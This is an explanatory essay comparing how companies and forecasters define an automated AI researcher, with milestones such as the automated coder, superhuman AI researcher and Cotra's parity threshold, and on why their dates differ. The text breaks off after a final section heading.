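# What Counts as an Automated AI Researcher: Competing Definitions and the Disagreement over Dates

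## The work of AI research and the dates in dispute

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that takes over some or all of the work of improving AI systems. That work, called AI research and development (AI R&D), consists of choosing, designing, coding, running and interpreting experiments, and building the infrastructure for them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leading AI companies aim to automate it. Forecasters follow the attempt closely because AI that improves AI could speed up every later improvement, a feedback loop known as recursive self-improvement.

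Several companies and forecasters have given dates for an automated AI researcher. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached the earlier of its two milestones and was making strong progress toward the other. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set both deadlines in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Anthropic made its prediction earlier, and *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, examined it in November 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads a forecasting nonprofit, published his forecast in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, gave his in spring 2026 in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering).

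| Speaker | Milestone | Date | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated research intern | September 2026 | Company goal, reached by OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company goal |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Company expectation |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Median forecast, April 2026 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | AI R&D parity, a little short of full automation | Early 2031 | Median forecast, spring 2026 |

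Some of these dates are compatible. A system that helps with well-defined tasks in 2026 and one that could stand in for nearly the whole research staff in 2031 may be stages of the same progression. Anthropic's date and Greenblatt's are harder to reconcile because they are about four years apart, yet an AI good enough for Anthropic's milestone could presumably do AI research as well. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes the general problem as "different people are talking about different things."

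Forecasts also go out of date quickly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone is harder than the automated coder, yet its forecast date is now earlier than the coder's was in April. Anyone who compares one person's April forecast with another's from November will mistake some changes of mind for disagreement.

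### Six phases of the work

Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, has listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI R&D in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The model for the list is O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations by their tasks. O\*NET's entry for computer research scientists contains lines as broad as analyzing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which is little help to someone who wants to know how much of a laboratory's work AI already does. Epoch AI sorts its own, finer list into six phases. One task from each:

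- Decide: choose whether to scale up a recipe for post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable product.
- Design: turn an idea for a new model architecture into a specification exact enough to code from.
- Build: write the code for the experiment.
- Run: watch a training run in progress, catch a fault and get the run back on course.
- Analyze: find out why the trained model scores badly on a benchmark.
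- Communicate: write a memo on the results for the people who will decide what comes next.

Few people at a large laboratory do all six phases. An infrastructure engineer may spend the week building and running, while the head of a team decides and analyzes and writes almost no code. Someone with a small project of their own may go through all six phases in a month. OpenAI calls all of these people researchers, because it uses the word for any member of its research organization, including staff who build infrastructure or manage projects. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a narrower definition that separates research from engineering. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, while research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and picking the next idea. An AI that "does a researcher's job" might therefore do two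 of the phases or all six.

The difference matters because some phases look much easier to automate than others. The AI researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) considered engineering tasks easier to automate than generating ideas. Agents' success can also vary within a single phase. In OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 35% of tasks in launching them.

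Automation also comes in degrees. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. At 3, the AI does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a human supervises, corrects and approves. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgment, which it acknowledges is quite subjective. Another difficulty is that the list describes how humans work, while AI systems might have no use for memos and might make progress by routes that look nothing like present research. Chan and colleagues add that human work could shift toward verifying that AI systems designed and ran their experiments correctly, which would add new tasks to the list as others were automated.

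### Uplift, research taste, time horizon and median

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. With a coding uplift of 2x, programmers are as useful as they would be if they worked twice as fast without AI. Many estimates of uplift rely on staff's reports of their own productivity. Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, has found that developers can overestimate their own gains.

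Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Greenblatt tried to automate several small safety research projects, and in his essay he calls poor taste the biggest remaining obstacle. The agents made somewhat bad choices or thought something was good when it was not. He often made up for this by having them carry out the project far more thoroughly, using extra cheap labor to improve quality.

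People disagree about dates partly because they disagree about how much taste matters. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental (scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, try again) and that AI systems already excel at this. Greenblatt partly agrees, since he thinks very fast engineers with mediocre taste would speed up research a great deal. But he also thinks that, at the recent rate of improvement, AI systems are at least several years from matching the taste of the top human experts. On Anthropic's view, a milestone that leaves taste to humans would already change the pace of the field, but it would matter much less if taste is the main limit on progress.

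A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI completes with a stated reliability, usually 50% or 80%. A 50% horizon of 12 hours means that the system succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours, not that the system works for 12 hours. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of early 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR's test suite contains few tasks of that length. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, METR could report only "at least" 16 hours.

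A horizon depends on the set of tasks being measured. For programming jobs that are easy to check and need no new ideas, Redwood Research's essay estimated that the 50% horizon in March 2026 was between a month and several years. For tasks picked at random inside AI companies, it estimated a horizon of one-third to one-half of METR's figure. No one knows how long a horizon would be needed to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. This uncertainty led Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, to prefer coding uplift as the basis of their forecast.

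Most individual forecasts in this debate are medians. Greenblatt's median of early 2031, for example, means that he thinks the milestone is as likely to arrive before then as it is to arrive later or never. The spread around a median can be wide. Greenblatt also gives a 30% chance that the same milestone arrives by the end of 2028, so quoting only the 30% or only the 2031 date gives very different impressions of the same forecast. OpenAI's March 2028 date is a goal, which a company may set even if it has less than even odds of meeting it. Anthropic's date is an expectation without stated odds. Neither date can be compared directly with the medians unless someone gives a probability for it.

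Subtracting one median date from another also gives a misleading estimate of the wait between two milestones. Greenblatt's medians for AI R&D parity and for top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, are about 3.5 years apart. But if parity comes before 2035, his median for the wait between them is only about 1.75 years. Each step has some chance of taking very long, and these chances add up, which pushes the later median back by more than the typical wait.

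### From automated tasks to faster progress

An AI can take over most of the tasks in a laboratory without speeding up the laboratory's progress by anything like the same proportion. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the simplest account of why. Suppose that a project takes humans 100 days, and that AI takes over a share f of the work and does it so fast that the time is not worth counting. Humans still need 100 × (1 − f) days for the rest, so

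speed-up = 1/(1 − f).

The project goes twice as fast with f = 0.5, ten times as fast with f = 0.9, and a hundred times as fast with f = 0.99, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few percent. One forecaster may use "nearly all of AI research" to mean 90% and another to mean 99%, in which case the laboratories they have in mind differ tenfold in speed. Anthropic reports a mild case of this effect in its own work, where human review of code became the new bottleneck once Claude, its AI model, was producing most of it.

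The formula leaves out the time AI takes to do its share of the work. If AI handles 90% of a project at ten times human speed, the gain is 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3x, rather than the formula's 10x. The formula also leaves out that laboratories can substitute one kind of work for another, as Greenblatt did when he traded thoroughness for taste, which can make the gain larger than the formula gives.

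Limited computing power takes away far more. An experiment that occupies a thousand chips for a week occupies them for a week whoever wrote the code, and a hundred times as many researchers would wait in line for the same machines. Thomas Kwa put this into an equation in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, where research output is a product of labor and computing power:

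R = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ

Here L is human labor, C is computing power, and the exponents α and ζ set how strongly output responds to each. The term 1/(1 − f) is Amdahl's law again, but now the exponent α shrinks it. Kwa's ranges imply an α between about 0.1 and 0.35. If the number of chips stays fixed, the equation gives these results:

| Share automated (f) | Speed-up of labor | Research output, α = 0.1 | Research output, α = 0.2 | Research output, α = 0.35 |
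|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x | 1.1x | 1.1x | 1.3x |
| 0.9 | 10x | 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.2x |
| 0.99 | 100x | 1.6x | 2.5x | 5.0x |

Even at 99% automation, then, a hundredfold increase in labor multiplies research output by between 1.6 and 5. Kwa calls his parameter values educated guesses, and the number of chips will not stay fixed. He assumes computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and most of his simulations still reach 300 to 3,000 times the research output by 2035. Scarce chips also make taste more valuable, since better-chosen experiments get more out of each chip.

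Other forecasters also distinguish automation from speed-up. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in 2025, estimates that an AI matching the best human coder would speed up algorithmic progress 5x, and one matching the best human researcher would speed it up 25x. Both multipliers are judgments. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, put the current speed-up at 1.5x or more, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. About six weeks later, METR researchers concluded that AI progress at the company was running at about twice its historical rate. They would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x, and they guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, as Lifland and colleagues report. METR's estimate is well below the fourfold output that Anthropic's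 staff had claimed in March. Waits for chips and reviewers could explain the gap, but so could staff overestimating their output when polled.

### Where definitions can differ

Two people who both speak of automated AI research may have different things in mind on any of six points.

- Range of tasks. The AI may have to do only the coding, or all six of Epoch AI's phases, or every kind of intellectual work, with AI research as one case among many.
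- Role left to humans. People may still set the goals and approve the results, as at level 4 of Epoch AI's scale, or they may have nothing left to do.
- Standard of comparison. The yardstick can be a junior employee, a typical researcher or the best one in the company. It can also be a choice between losses: whether a company would suffer more without its AIs or without its people.
- Cost and speed. An AI that equals the best researcher but costs more and exists in one copy adds one colleague to the staff. Thousands of cheap, fast copies of the same AI would be a new workforce.
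- Ability or actual use. A company might have a system that could replace its researchers and keep the researchers anyway. Chan and colleagues accordingly measure the two separately, with tests of capability on one side and figures such as headcount and the use of researchers' time on the other.
- Who judges. OpenAI declared its intern milestone reached on the strength of its own measurements. Outsiders may learn of a milestone late if the company keeps its most capable systems in-house, a problem that Redwood Research raised about Anthropic's prediction. Access for outside evaluators solves this only in part: four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for their estimate of November 2026, and the company then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

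## How forecasters define the milestones

Daniel Kokotajlo's group divides AI research into coding and research taste and sets milestones for both. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Thomas Kwa have each defined full automation of AI R&D as a whole, with different thresholds. Kokotajlo's group has also rewritten its definitions since 2025, so the same name can refer to two quite different systems.

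### The superhuman coder

The superhuman coder (SC) was the headline milestone of the forecast behind AI 2027. Under the definition in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a company with an SC could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent would complete coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents must also be able to handle coding tasks in any human researcher's area of expertise.

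AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) restates this as a thought experiment about a project where every coder is as good as the best one, works at 30 times normal speed, and is replaced by 30 copies. An AI is a superhuman coder if it is as productive on its own as all of those coders together. For a company with 500 coders, the imaginary workforce would number 15,000 and do as much work in a day as 450,000 copies of the best coder working at normal speed.

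The 2025 documents disagree on how many agents a company needs. Lifland and Jurkovic multiply the number of research engineers by 30, while AI 2027's takeoff forecast multiplies the number of human researchers by 30. A company with 500 research engineers on a research staff of 2,000 would need 15,000 agents under the first definition and 60,000 under the second.

Coding here means writing the code for experiments, running it and monitoring the run. This roughly covers the building and running phases on Epoch AI's list of six. People still choose the experiments and interpret the results, and in AI 2027's main scenario a few elite scientists direct large teams of agents. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a frontier company, but they did not require this.

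### The automated coder

In December 2025 the group moved to a weaker milestone, the automated coder (AC). AIs count as automated coders if a present-day company could replace all its human coders with them, using 5% of its computing power to run them, and its project would go as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI.

The automated coder is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder. The AIs have to match the company's actual coders, including the mediocre ones, rather than a staff made up entirely of its best. They do not have to be 30 times as fast or do the work of 30 times as many people. Only their total output counts, so many slow agents could replace a smaller number of fast engineers, whereas each superhuman coder has to be fast individually. Both definitions set the computing budget at 5%, so any superhuman coder is also an automated coder.

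The engineers in the comparison are also easier to match than it looks, because they have to work without AI. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median estimate in August 2026 was that AI already made software engineers at the leading companies twice as productive. If he is right, an automated coder would only have to match half of what those engineers now produce with AI.

On paper, the two milestones differ 900-fold in labor (30 times the speed and 30 times as many AIs), before counting the difference between the best coder and the rest. Yet AI Futures Project describes the superhuman coder as only "somewhat stronger," which makes sense if AI systems quickly get cheaper and faster. In April 2025, Lifland's median estimate was that AIs able to do the work at human cost and speed would need about seven more months of progress, at the 2024 rate, to become 30 times faster and 30 times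 more numerous. His 80% interval ran from one month to four years.

The group later changed the wording. By April 2026 the automated coder was the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, as AI Futures Project put it. In the August version the company is the one in the lead. The old and new wordings compare the same two situations, AIs without engineers and engineers without AIs. They would pick out the same moment if the company cared only about coding speed and ran its AIs on exactly 5% of today's computing power. There are several reasons why they might not:

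- The newer wording has no limit on computing power. A company that needed 15% of its chips to replace its engineers would fail the December test, but it might still prefer the AIs.
- The December test puts the AI into a company of the present day. The newer wording takes the company as it will be when the AI arrives, probably with more chips per employee. With the growth rates that Kwa assumes in METR's model (computing power up 2.6-fold a year, staff doubling), a company would have about 1.7 times as much computing power per employee after two years.
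- A preference takes in more than speed. Laying off engineers saves their salaries, which favors the AIs, but a cautious company might want to keep people who understand its code and can answer for it.
- Software engineers do more than code. They also plan, review and talk to the rest of the company, and all of that goes when they go.

More computing power would bring the milestone forward, while caution and the job's wider scope would delay it. The two wordings are therefore similar but not equivalent, and it is hard to tell which an AI would satisfy first.

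AI Futures Project also describes the automated coder as an AI that can fully automate a project's coding and replace its entire coding staff. This third description could mislead more than the other two, because a reader might conclude that the engineers would have nothing left to contribute. Neither of the more detailed wordings requires that.

### The superhuman AI researcher and TED-AI

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) also chooses the experiments. The original definition, from April 2025, required it to do the job of the best human AI researcher 30 times faster and with 30 times more agents, using the same 5% computing budget.

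Coding is part of AI research, so under the 2025 definitions a superhuman coder would arrive before a superhuman AI researcher or at the same time. AI 2027 gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, or very close to one. One reason was that people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. Another was that a great engineer and a great scientist might differ mainly in what they know. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought a gap more likely, since coding provides more training data and can be checked with tests, while it takes judgment to tell whether a piece of research has contributed to the field.

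In December 2025, AI Futures Project dropped both factors of 30 from its definition of a superhuman AI researcher and set separate requirements for coding and research taste. The system must qualify as an automated coder using the usual 5% of computing power. With another 1%, it must have research taste as good as the company developing it would have if all the company's human researchers were as skilled as its best one. The allowance for taste is smaller because companies currently use less human labor to choose experiments than to code.

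The new definition sets a higher standard for taste than for coding. The AI has to match an ordinary staff at coding, but its taste has to match that of a hypothetical staff of only top researchers. In August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both had a median estimate that the top researcher gets about four times as much value from each selected experiment as the median researcher does. A company whose AIs had only ordinary taste and coding ability could replace all its researchers and continue at the old human pace, but it still would not have a superhuman AI researcher.

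The revision also means that a superhuman coder no longer has to arrive before a superhuman AI researcher, because the new definition requires the researcher to code only as well as an automated coder. A 2025 forecast for the superhuman coder and a 2026 forecast for the superhuman AI researcher therefore refer to milestones that could come in either order.

AI Futures Project's short definition of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is an AI that at least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, not only at AI research. A reader commenting on the group's April 2026 update called this useless without a definition of "virtually," and compared it to predicting when spaceships will travel at almost the speed of light, where 99% is much harder to reach than 98%. The objection is fair to the short definition, but the group had given a number in a longer version the previous December.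 In that version, the AI gets the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, and must then be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It only has to be able to do any 10% of them at a time, using half of the country's AI computing power.

Kokotajlo's group expects TED-AI to come after the superhuman AI researcher. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland put coding first, then all AI research, then artificial general intelligence. The definitions do not guarantee that order. AI research could fall within the 5% of remote jobs that TED-AI need not cover, and an AI could pass the TED-AI test while using far more computing power per job than the definition of a superhuman AI researcher allows. The group calls its translation from research ability to general ability very rough.

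### Three versions of full automation

Greenblatt defined full automation of AI R&D while working out what Anthropic's prediction would require. Under his definition, which Redwood Research published, AIs can advance AI without human help, at a rate at least comparable to that with human labor. The AIs may occasionally ask people how to resolve a trade-off between priorities, or get other help rarely enough that it does not slow progress. The supply of data and computing power can also be fixed, so the AIs do not have to gather data from the physical world.

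Progress "with human labor" could mean the progress people would make by themselves or the progress they make with the AI tools of the time. If those tools already make researchers several times faster, the second reading sets a standard several times harder to meet. Greenblatt's forecast of spring 2026 suggests a meaning closer to the second, since he described AI R&D parity as a little short of full automation.

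Cotra's definition is less ambiguous. AI R&D is fully automated if the leading AI company at the time could fire all its technical staff and its rate of technical progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, she calls the 25% a pretty arbitrary threshold, which anyone can raise for an easier milestone or lower for a harder one. The company keeps its AIs, so the test compares AIs alone with people and AIs working together. The company also loses both its researchers and its engineers. In the later test for an automated coder, it loses its software engineers but presumably keeps its researchers, many of whom can write code when the AIs get stuck.

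Kwa's milestone, in METR's forecasting model, is the automation of 99% of AI R&D tasks. Of the three milestones, only this one assumes that no employees leave the company. Humans do the remaining 1% of tasks, and the effective supply of labor rises a hundredfold, as Amdahl's law implies. Kwa does not set a separate milestone for research taste, because he regards early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding involves.

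The 99% milestone is demanding because it implies a hundredfold increase in labor across all of AI R&D, far more than present systems provide. It is also lenient because, taken literally, a company could pass it and still be unable to do any research without human staff. Kwa assumes that AIs never completely automate the last tasks and that no other kind of work can substitute for them, so in his equation research output is zero without humans, whether automation is at 99% or 99.99%. He meant the assumption to be conservative, and in practice AIs would probably do the last 1% badly rather than not at all. Kokotajlo's group considers a permanent human advantage unrealistic, so its own model assumes that AIs eventually do all coding tasks.

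None of the three definitions covers chip manufacturing. Cotra has separate thresholds for what she calls AI production, meaning everything that goes into making and running AI systems, from chip factories to power plants. She expects most of these thresholds to be reached later than the research ones, because AIs would first have to learn many physical skills and people would have to build the machines for them to operate.

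### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra places her definition on a longer scale with three thresholds, and she explains the lowest with farming. Without tractors, seed drills and combine harvesters, modern farm yields would probably fall by well over 90%. If every human stopped working on farms, however, output would fall to zero and people would starve, just as they would have in the year 1000. According to Cotra, every major sector of the economy has so far depended on human workers in this way.

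A sector reaches adequacy when it would still produce something, even if very badly, with all the humans removed. Cotra thinks AI research is not there yet. She expects that if teams of AI agents replaced everyone, they would get catastrophically stuck and research would stop within weeks. She is not certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing huge amounts of terrible code might push the field forward a little over years.

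At parity, losing the AIs would slow the sector down more than losing all the humans would. Humans could still be better at many important tasks, and firing them could do great damage. Cotra describes her definition of full automation as somewhat beyond parity.

A field reaches supremacy when its output would rise if the humans left. Chess has reached this stage, since the way to win the most games per dollar is to let computers play alone. A human with a computer can draw against another computer by accepting every move their own computer suggests, but then the human contributes nothing. In an industry that had reached supremacy, people would not be worth the trouble of working with them or the cost of feeding them.

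The losses in the farming example add up to far more than 100% because humans and machines are complements, meaning each makes the other more productive. For the same reason, the size of a loss is a poor measure of how close machines are to working alone. Losing farm machinery would cut output by over 90% and losing farm workers would cut it by 100%, so the two look nearly level, although the machinery has not even reached adequacy.

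### The automated coder as a parity test

The newer definition of the automated coder is very close to a parity test confined to coding. A company considers losing either its engineers or its AIs and chooses the smaller loss. The main difference from Cotra's test is that Cotra measures the loss in output, while Kokotajlo's group relies on the company's preference, which can reflect salaries and risk. The December definition is also a parity test, but it adds a computing budget.

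The effect of parity on a company depends on how strongly people and AIs complement each other. Suppose that a coding project consists of 95 routine tasks and 5 hard ones. Engineers working without AI need a day for each task, so they take 100 days. AIs working without engineers finish the routine tasks almost instantly but need 20 days for each hard one, so they also take 100 days. The company has therefore reached parity in coding and has an automated coder. But if the AIs do the routine tasks and the engineers do the hard ones, the project takes 5 days, so firing the engineers would make it 20 times slower.

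The outcome changes as the AIs improve at the hard tasks:

| AIs' time per hard task | AIs alone | Engineers alone | Both together | Threshold reached in coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never finish | Never | 100 days | 5 days | None |
| 200 days | 1,000 days | 100 days | 5 days | Adequacy |
| 20 days | 100 days | 100 days | 5 days | Parity (automated coder) |
| 1.3 days | 6.5 days | 100 days | 5 days | Cotra's limit of a 25% slowdown |
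| Half a day | 2.5 days | 100 days | 3 days, if the engineers now cost more time than they save | Supremacy |

To get from parity to Cotra's limit, the AIs in this example have to become about 15 times faster at the hard tasks. Two people who both expect "full automation of coding" could therefore be expecting very different systems, if one means an automated coder and the other uses Cotra's definition.

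The example is simplified, but its 20-fold difference comes from the forecasters' estimates. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the coding uplift at the arrival of the automated coder was 20x, and AI Futures Project's full model gave 32x. By the group's own figures, engineers would be extremely valuable when AI could first replace them. An automated coder working alone only matches engineers working alone, so if engineers and AIs together do 20 times as much, firing the engineers would cut the company's coding output by 95%, or by 97% at 32x.

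A company's research would slow down less than its coding, because research also depends on chips. If AIs had reached parity in all of AI R&D with the same 20-fold complementarity, losing the humans would cut labor to a twentieth of its previous level. By Kwa's equation, research output would then fall by 26% to 65%, depending on α, the exponent on labor. Even a 26% loss is just over Cotra's limit. With complementarity this strong, her version of full automation would therefore come after parity, as she expects.

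If AIs and human researchers could replace each other on any task, full automation might come before parity. Suppose that the AIs supply a third as much labor as the staff and that α is 0.2. Losing the staff would then slow progress by 24%, which is within Cotra's limit, while losing the AIs would slow it by only 6%. AI R&D would be fully automated by her definition before reaching parity, because chips would be so scarce that extra researchers of any kind added little. This case is unlikely, since present AIs and researchers are good at different things. But it shows that whether a company meets a threshold for lost progress depends partly on how many chips it has.

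### A choice no company will face

No company is likely to test how much it depends on its technical staff by firing all of them. One commenter on AI Futures Project's April 2026 update objected that the automated coder rests on a "purely hypothetical decision that no company actually faces." Imagining the decision may not settle a dispute either, because a company that gave up either its engineers or its AIs would suffer badly and fall behind its competitors, and observers could still disagree about which loss would have been worse. The answer becomes obvious only when a company is already far past the threshold and has let its engineers go because they were no longer worth their pay.

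The group accepted these weaknesses and asked for a better idea, since it had considered several alternatives and thought them all worse. Another reader suggested comparing what a company spends on AI with what it pays its software engineers. When the first amount approaches the second, the company evidently values AI and its engineers about equally, even if it hasn't laid anyone off.

Accountants can measure what a company spends on AI, but the company pays the going price, which may be far below what it would lose without AI. If prices fall fast enough, AIs could take over most of the coding while the bill shrinks. A company might also spend heavily on AIs that still needed engineers for every hard task, like those in the first row of the coding example. Comparing the two bills would show how the company divides its budget, which is useful, but not whether AIs had reached parity.

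Kwa suggests instead estimating the share of tasks that are automated, using records of what agents do at work, controlled trials of uplift, or laboratory staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. His model uses Amdahl's law to convert uplift directly into an automated share. Parity compares the loss from removing the AI with the loss from removing the people. An uplift trial measures the first loss by taking the AI away from some of the work, but forecasters still have to judge the second.

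Uplift alone doesn't show how close AIs are to automating coding. In the coding example, uplift is 20x both when the AIs can't finish any hard tasks and when they are nearly as quick as the engineers. To predict from uplift when an automated coder will arrive, AI Futures Project's model needs assumptions about how difficult coding tasks are and how quickly AIs get through them. The accuracy of the predicted date depends on those assumptions.

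The required time horizon is also in dispute, even inside the group. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder needs was one year, while Lifland's was 125 years. In reply to a reader of AI Futures Project, Lifland explained that Kokotajlo thinks a lower success rate would be enough and that the tasks are shorter. They also count differently when many people work on one task in parallel. Kokotajlo adds that the AI may only have to manage tasks long enough for it to start improving faster than the tasks get harder, an argument Lifland says he does not fully understand. Forecasters who agree on a definition can therefore still expect very different systems to meet it. On AXRP, Lifland said that people "disagree wildly" about the ability an automated coder needs.

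Cotra expects AIs to pass her lowest threshold, adequacy, without anyone being able to tell, because nobody would hand research over to AIs that might be barely able to do it. The higher thresholds should be easier to recognize, if only because companies would have more reason to test AIs by letting them work alone.

### Which milestones can be put in order

Most forecasters expect AI to match humans at coding before it matches them in research taste, but no definition guarantees that order. Brendan Halstead, one of Lifland's co-authors, mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, matched expert humans in research taste. The result covers only tasks with checkable answers. If it holds more widely, AIs could reach parity with humans in AI R&D as a whole while engineers are still better at coding.

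Each milestone in the table is harder to reach than those above it, except where the last column marks a pair as having no fixed order. Supremacy could come before or after the superhuman coder and either superhuman AI researcher, because it requires no particular speed, number of copies or computing budget. The table omits two features on which definitions can differ, because they are the same for every milestone. All the definitions concern what AIs could do, whether or not a company uses them that way, and none specifies who decides whether a milestone has been reached.

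| Milestone | Range of tasks | Role left to humans | Standard of comparison | Cost and speed | No fixed order with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research adequacy (Cotra) | All AI R&D | None | Any progress at all | No requirement | – |
| Automated coder (2026 wording) | Coding | Choosing and interpreting experiments | Engineers without AI | Whatever the company would accept | AI research adequacy |
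| Superhuman coder | Coding | Choosing and interpreting experiments | The company's best coder | 30x speed, 30x as many agents, 5% of computing power | AI research adequacy |
| AI research parity (Cotra) | All AI R&D | None | Human staff without AI | No requirement | Automated coder, superhuman coder |
| Full automation (Greenblatt) | All AI R&D | Rare advice | Progress with human labor, with or without AI tools | Works with a fixed supply of chips and data | Automated coder, superhuman coder |
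| Full automation (Cotra) | All AI R&D | None | More than 75% of the progress of staff and AIs together | No requirement | Automated coder, superhuman coder, AI research parity, Greenblatt's full automation |
| 99% automation (Kwa) | 99% of AI R&D | The last 1% of tasks | Share of tasks | AIs much faster than humans on automated tasks | Every milestone above |
| Superhuman AI researcher (December 2025) | All AI R&D | None | Top researcher for taste, ordinary staff for coding | 1% of computing power for taste, 5% for coding | Superhuman coder, full automation in all three versions |
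| Superhuman AI researcher (April 2025) | All AI R&D | None | The company's best researcher | 30x speed, 30x as many agents, 5% of computing power | None |
| AI research supremacy (Cotra) | All AI R&D | None, since they would slow the work down | Staff and AIs together | AIs alone give more for the money | Superhuman coder, both superhuman AI researchers |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | The remaining 5% of US remote jobs | Top human experts | Any 10% of US remote jobs on half the country's AI computing power | Every milestone above, if AI research falls in the remaining 5% |

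## How OpenAI and Anthropic define the milestones

OpenAI and Anthropic introduced their milestones in a livestream, an essay and a policy submission, and people at both companies have described the same milestones in different words. Some of these differences in wording would change whether a particular AI system qualifies.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI's leaders discussed an automated researcher before they gave dates for it. In September 2025 the venture capital firm a16z published *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*, a conversation with two of them (Pachocki, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Its introduction described OpenAI's "bigger bet" as an automated researcher that could generate new ideas with real economic impact.

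A month later, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented two goals with dates in a livestream, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025). Pachocki said OpenAI planned to have, by September 2026, "quite capable AI research interns" that would meaningfully accelerate its researchers by using a significant amount of computing power. Altman described the goal as "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant." On X he added that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models.

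Neither man listed the tasks an intern would do when they presented the goal, but Pachocki said OpenAI could judge its progress by how long people would need to do the tasks its models can perform. He put this at about five hours for the models of the time, and cited competitions such as the International Olympiad in Informatics.

In March 2026 he again described the intern by the length of the tasks it could handle, saying in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) that people would be able to delegate tasks to it "that would take a person a few days." The magazine described the intern as an autonomous system that takes on a few specific research problems "by itself," which was the magazine's phrase, not a quotation from OpenAI.

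If a few days means three days of eight hours, the intern's tasks are about five times as long as the competitions. To close that gap in eleven months, the length of tasks that models can complete would have to double about every five months. However, the comparison overstates the ability of the 2025 models, because contest problems are fully specified, unlike many research tasks.

Pachocki gave a fuller account on the podcast Unsupervised Learning in April 2026 (*OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*). He said an intern differs from a fully automated researcher in how long it can work mostly autonomously and in how specific its instructions have to be. He said a person could give an intern a particular idea for improving a model or running an evaluation differently, but he did not expect any system that year to respond usefully to a request like "go solve alignment"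 (alignment means making AI act in line with human intentions and values).

OpenAI published its definition of an automated research intern in September 2026, when it declared the goal met. It defined the intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction," at least some of them long enough to occupy a skilled researcher for a few days.

| Date | Source of the wording | Work the intern does | Role of people | Other conditions |
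|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pachocki | Research, not specified further | Researchers who work faster because of it | Meaningful acceleration, heavy use of computing power |
| October 2025 | Altman | Research assistance | Researchers with an assistant | Intern level |
| March 2026 | Pachocki | Tasks that take a person a few days | Delegate the tasks | None |
| March 2026 | MIT Technology Review | A few specific research problems | None during the work ("by itself") | None |
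| April 2026 | Pachocki | Specific technical ideas | Supply the ideas | Works mostly autonomously |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Well-defined tasks, some of which take a skilled researcher a few days | Direct the work | None |

### "By itself" and "under human direction"

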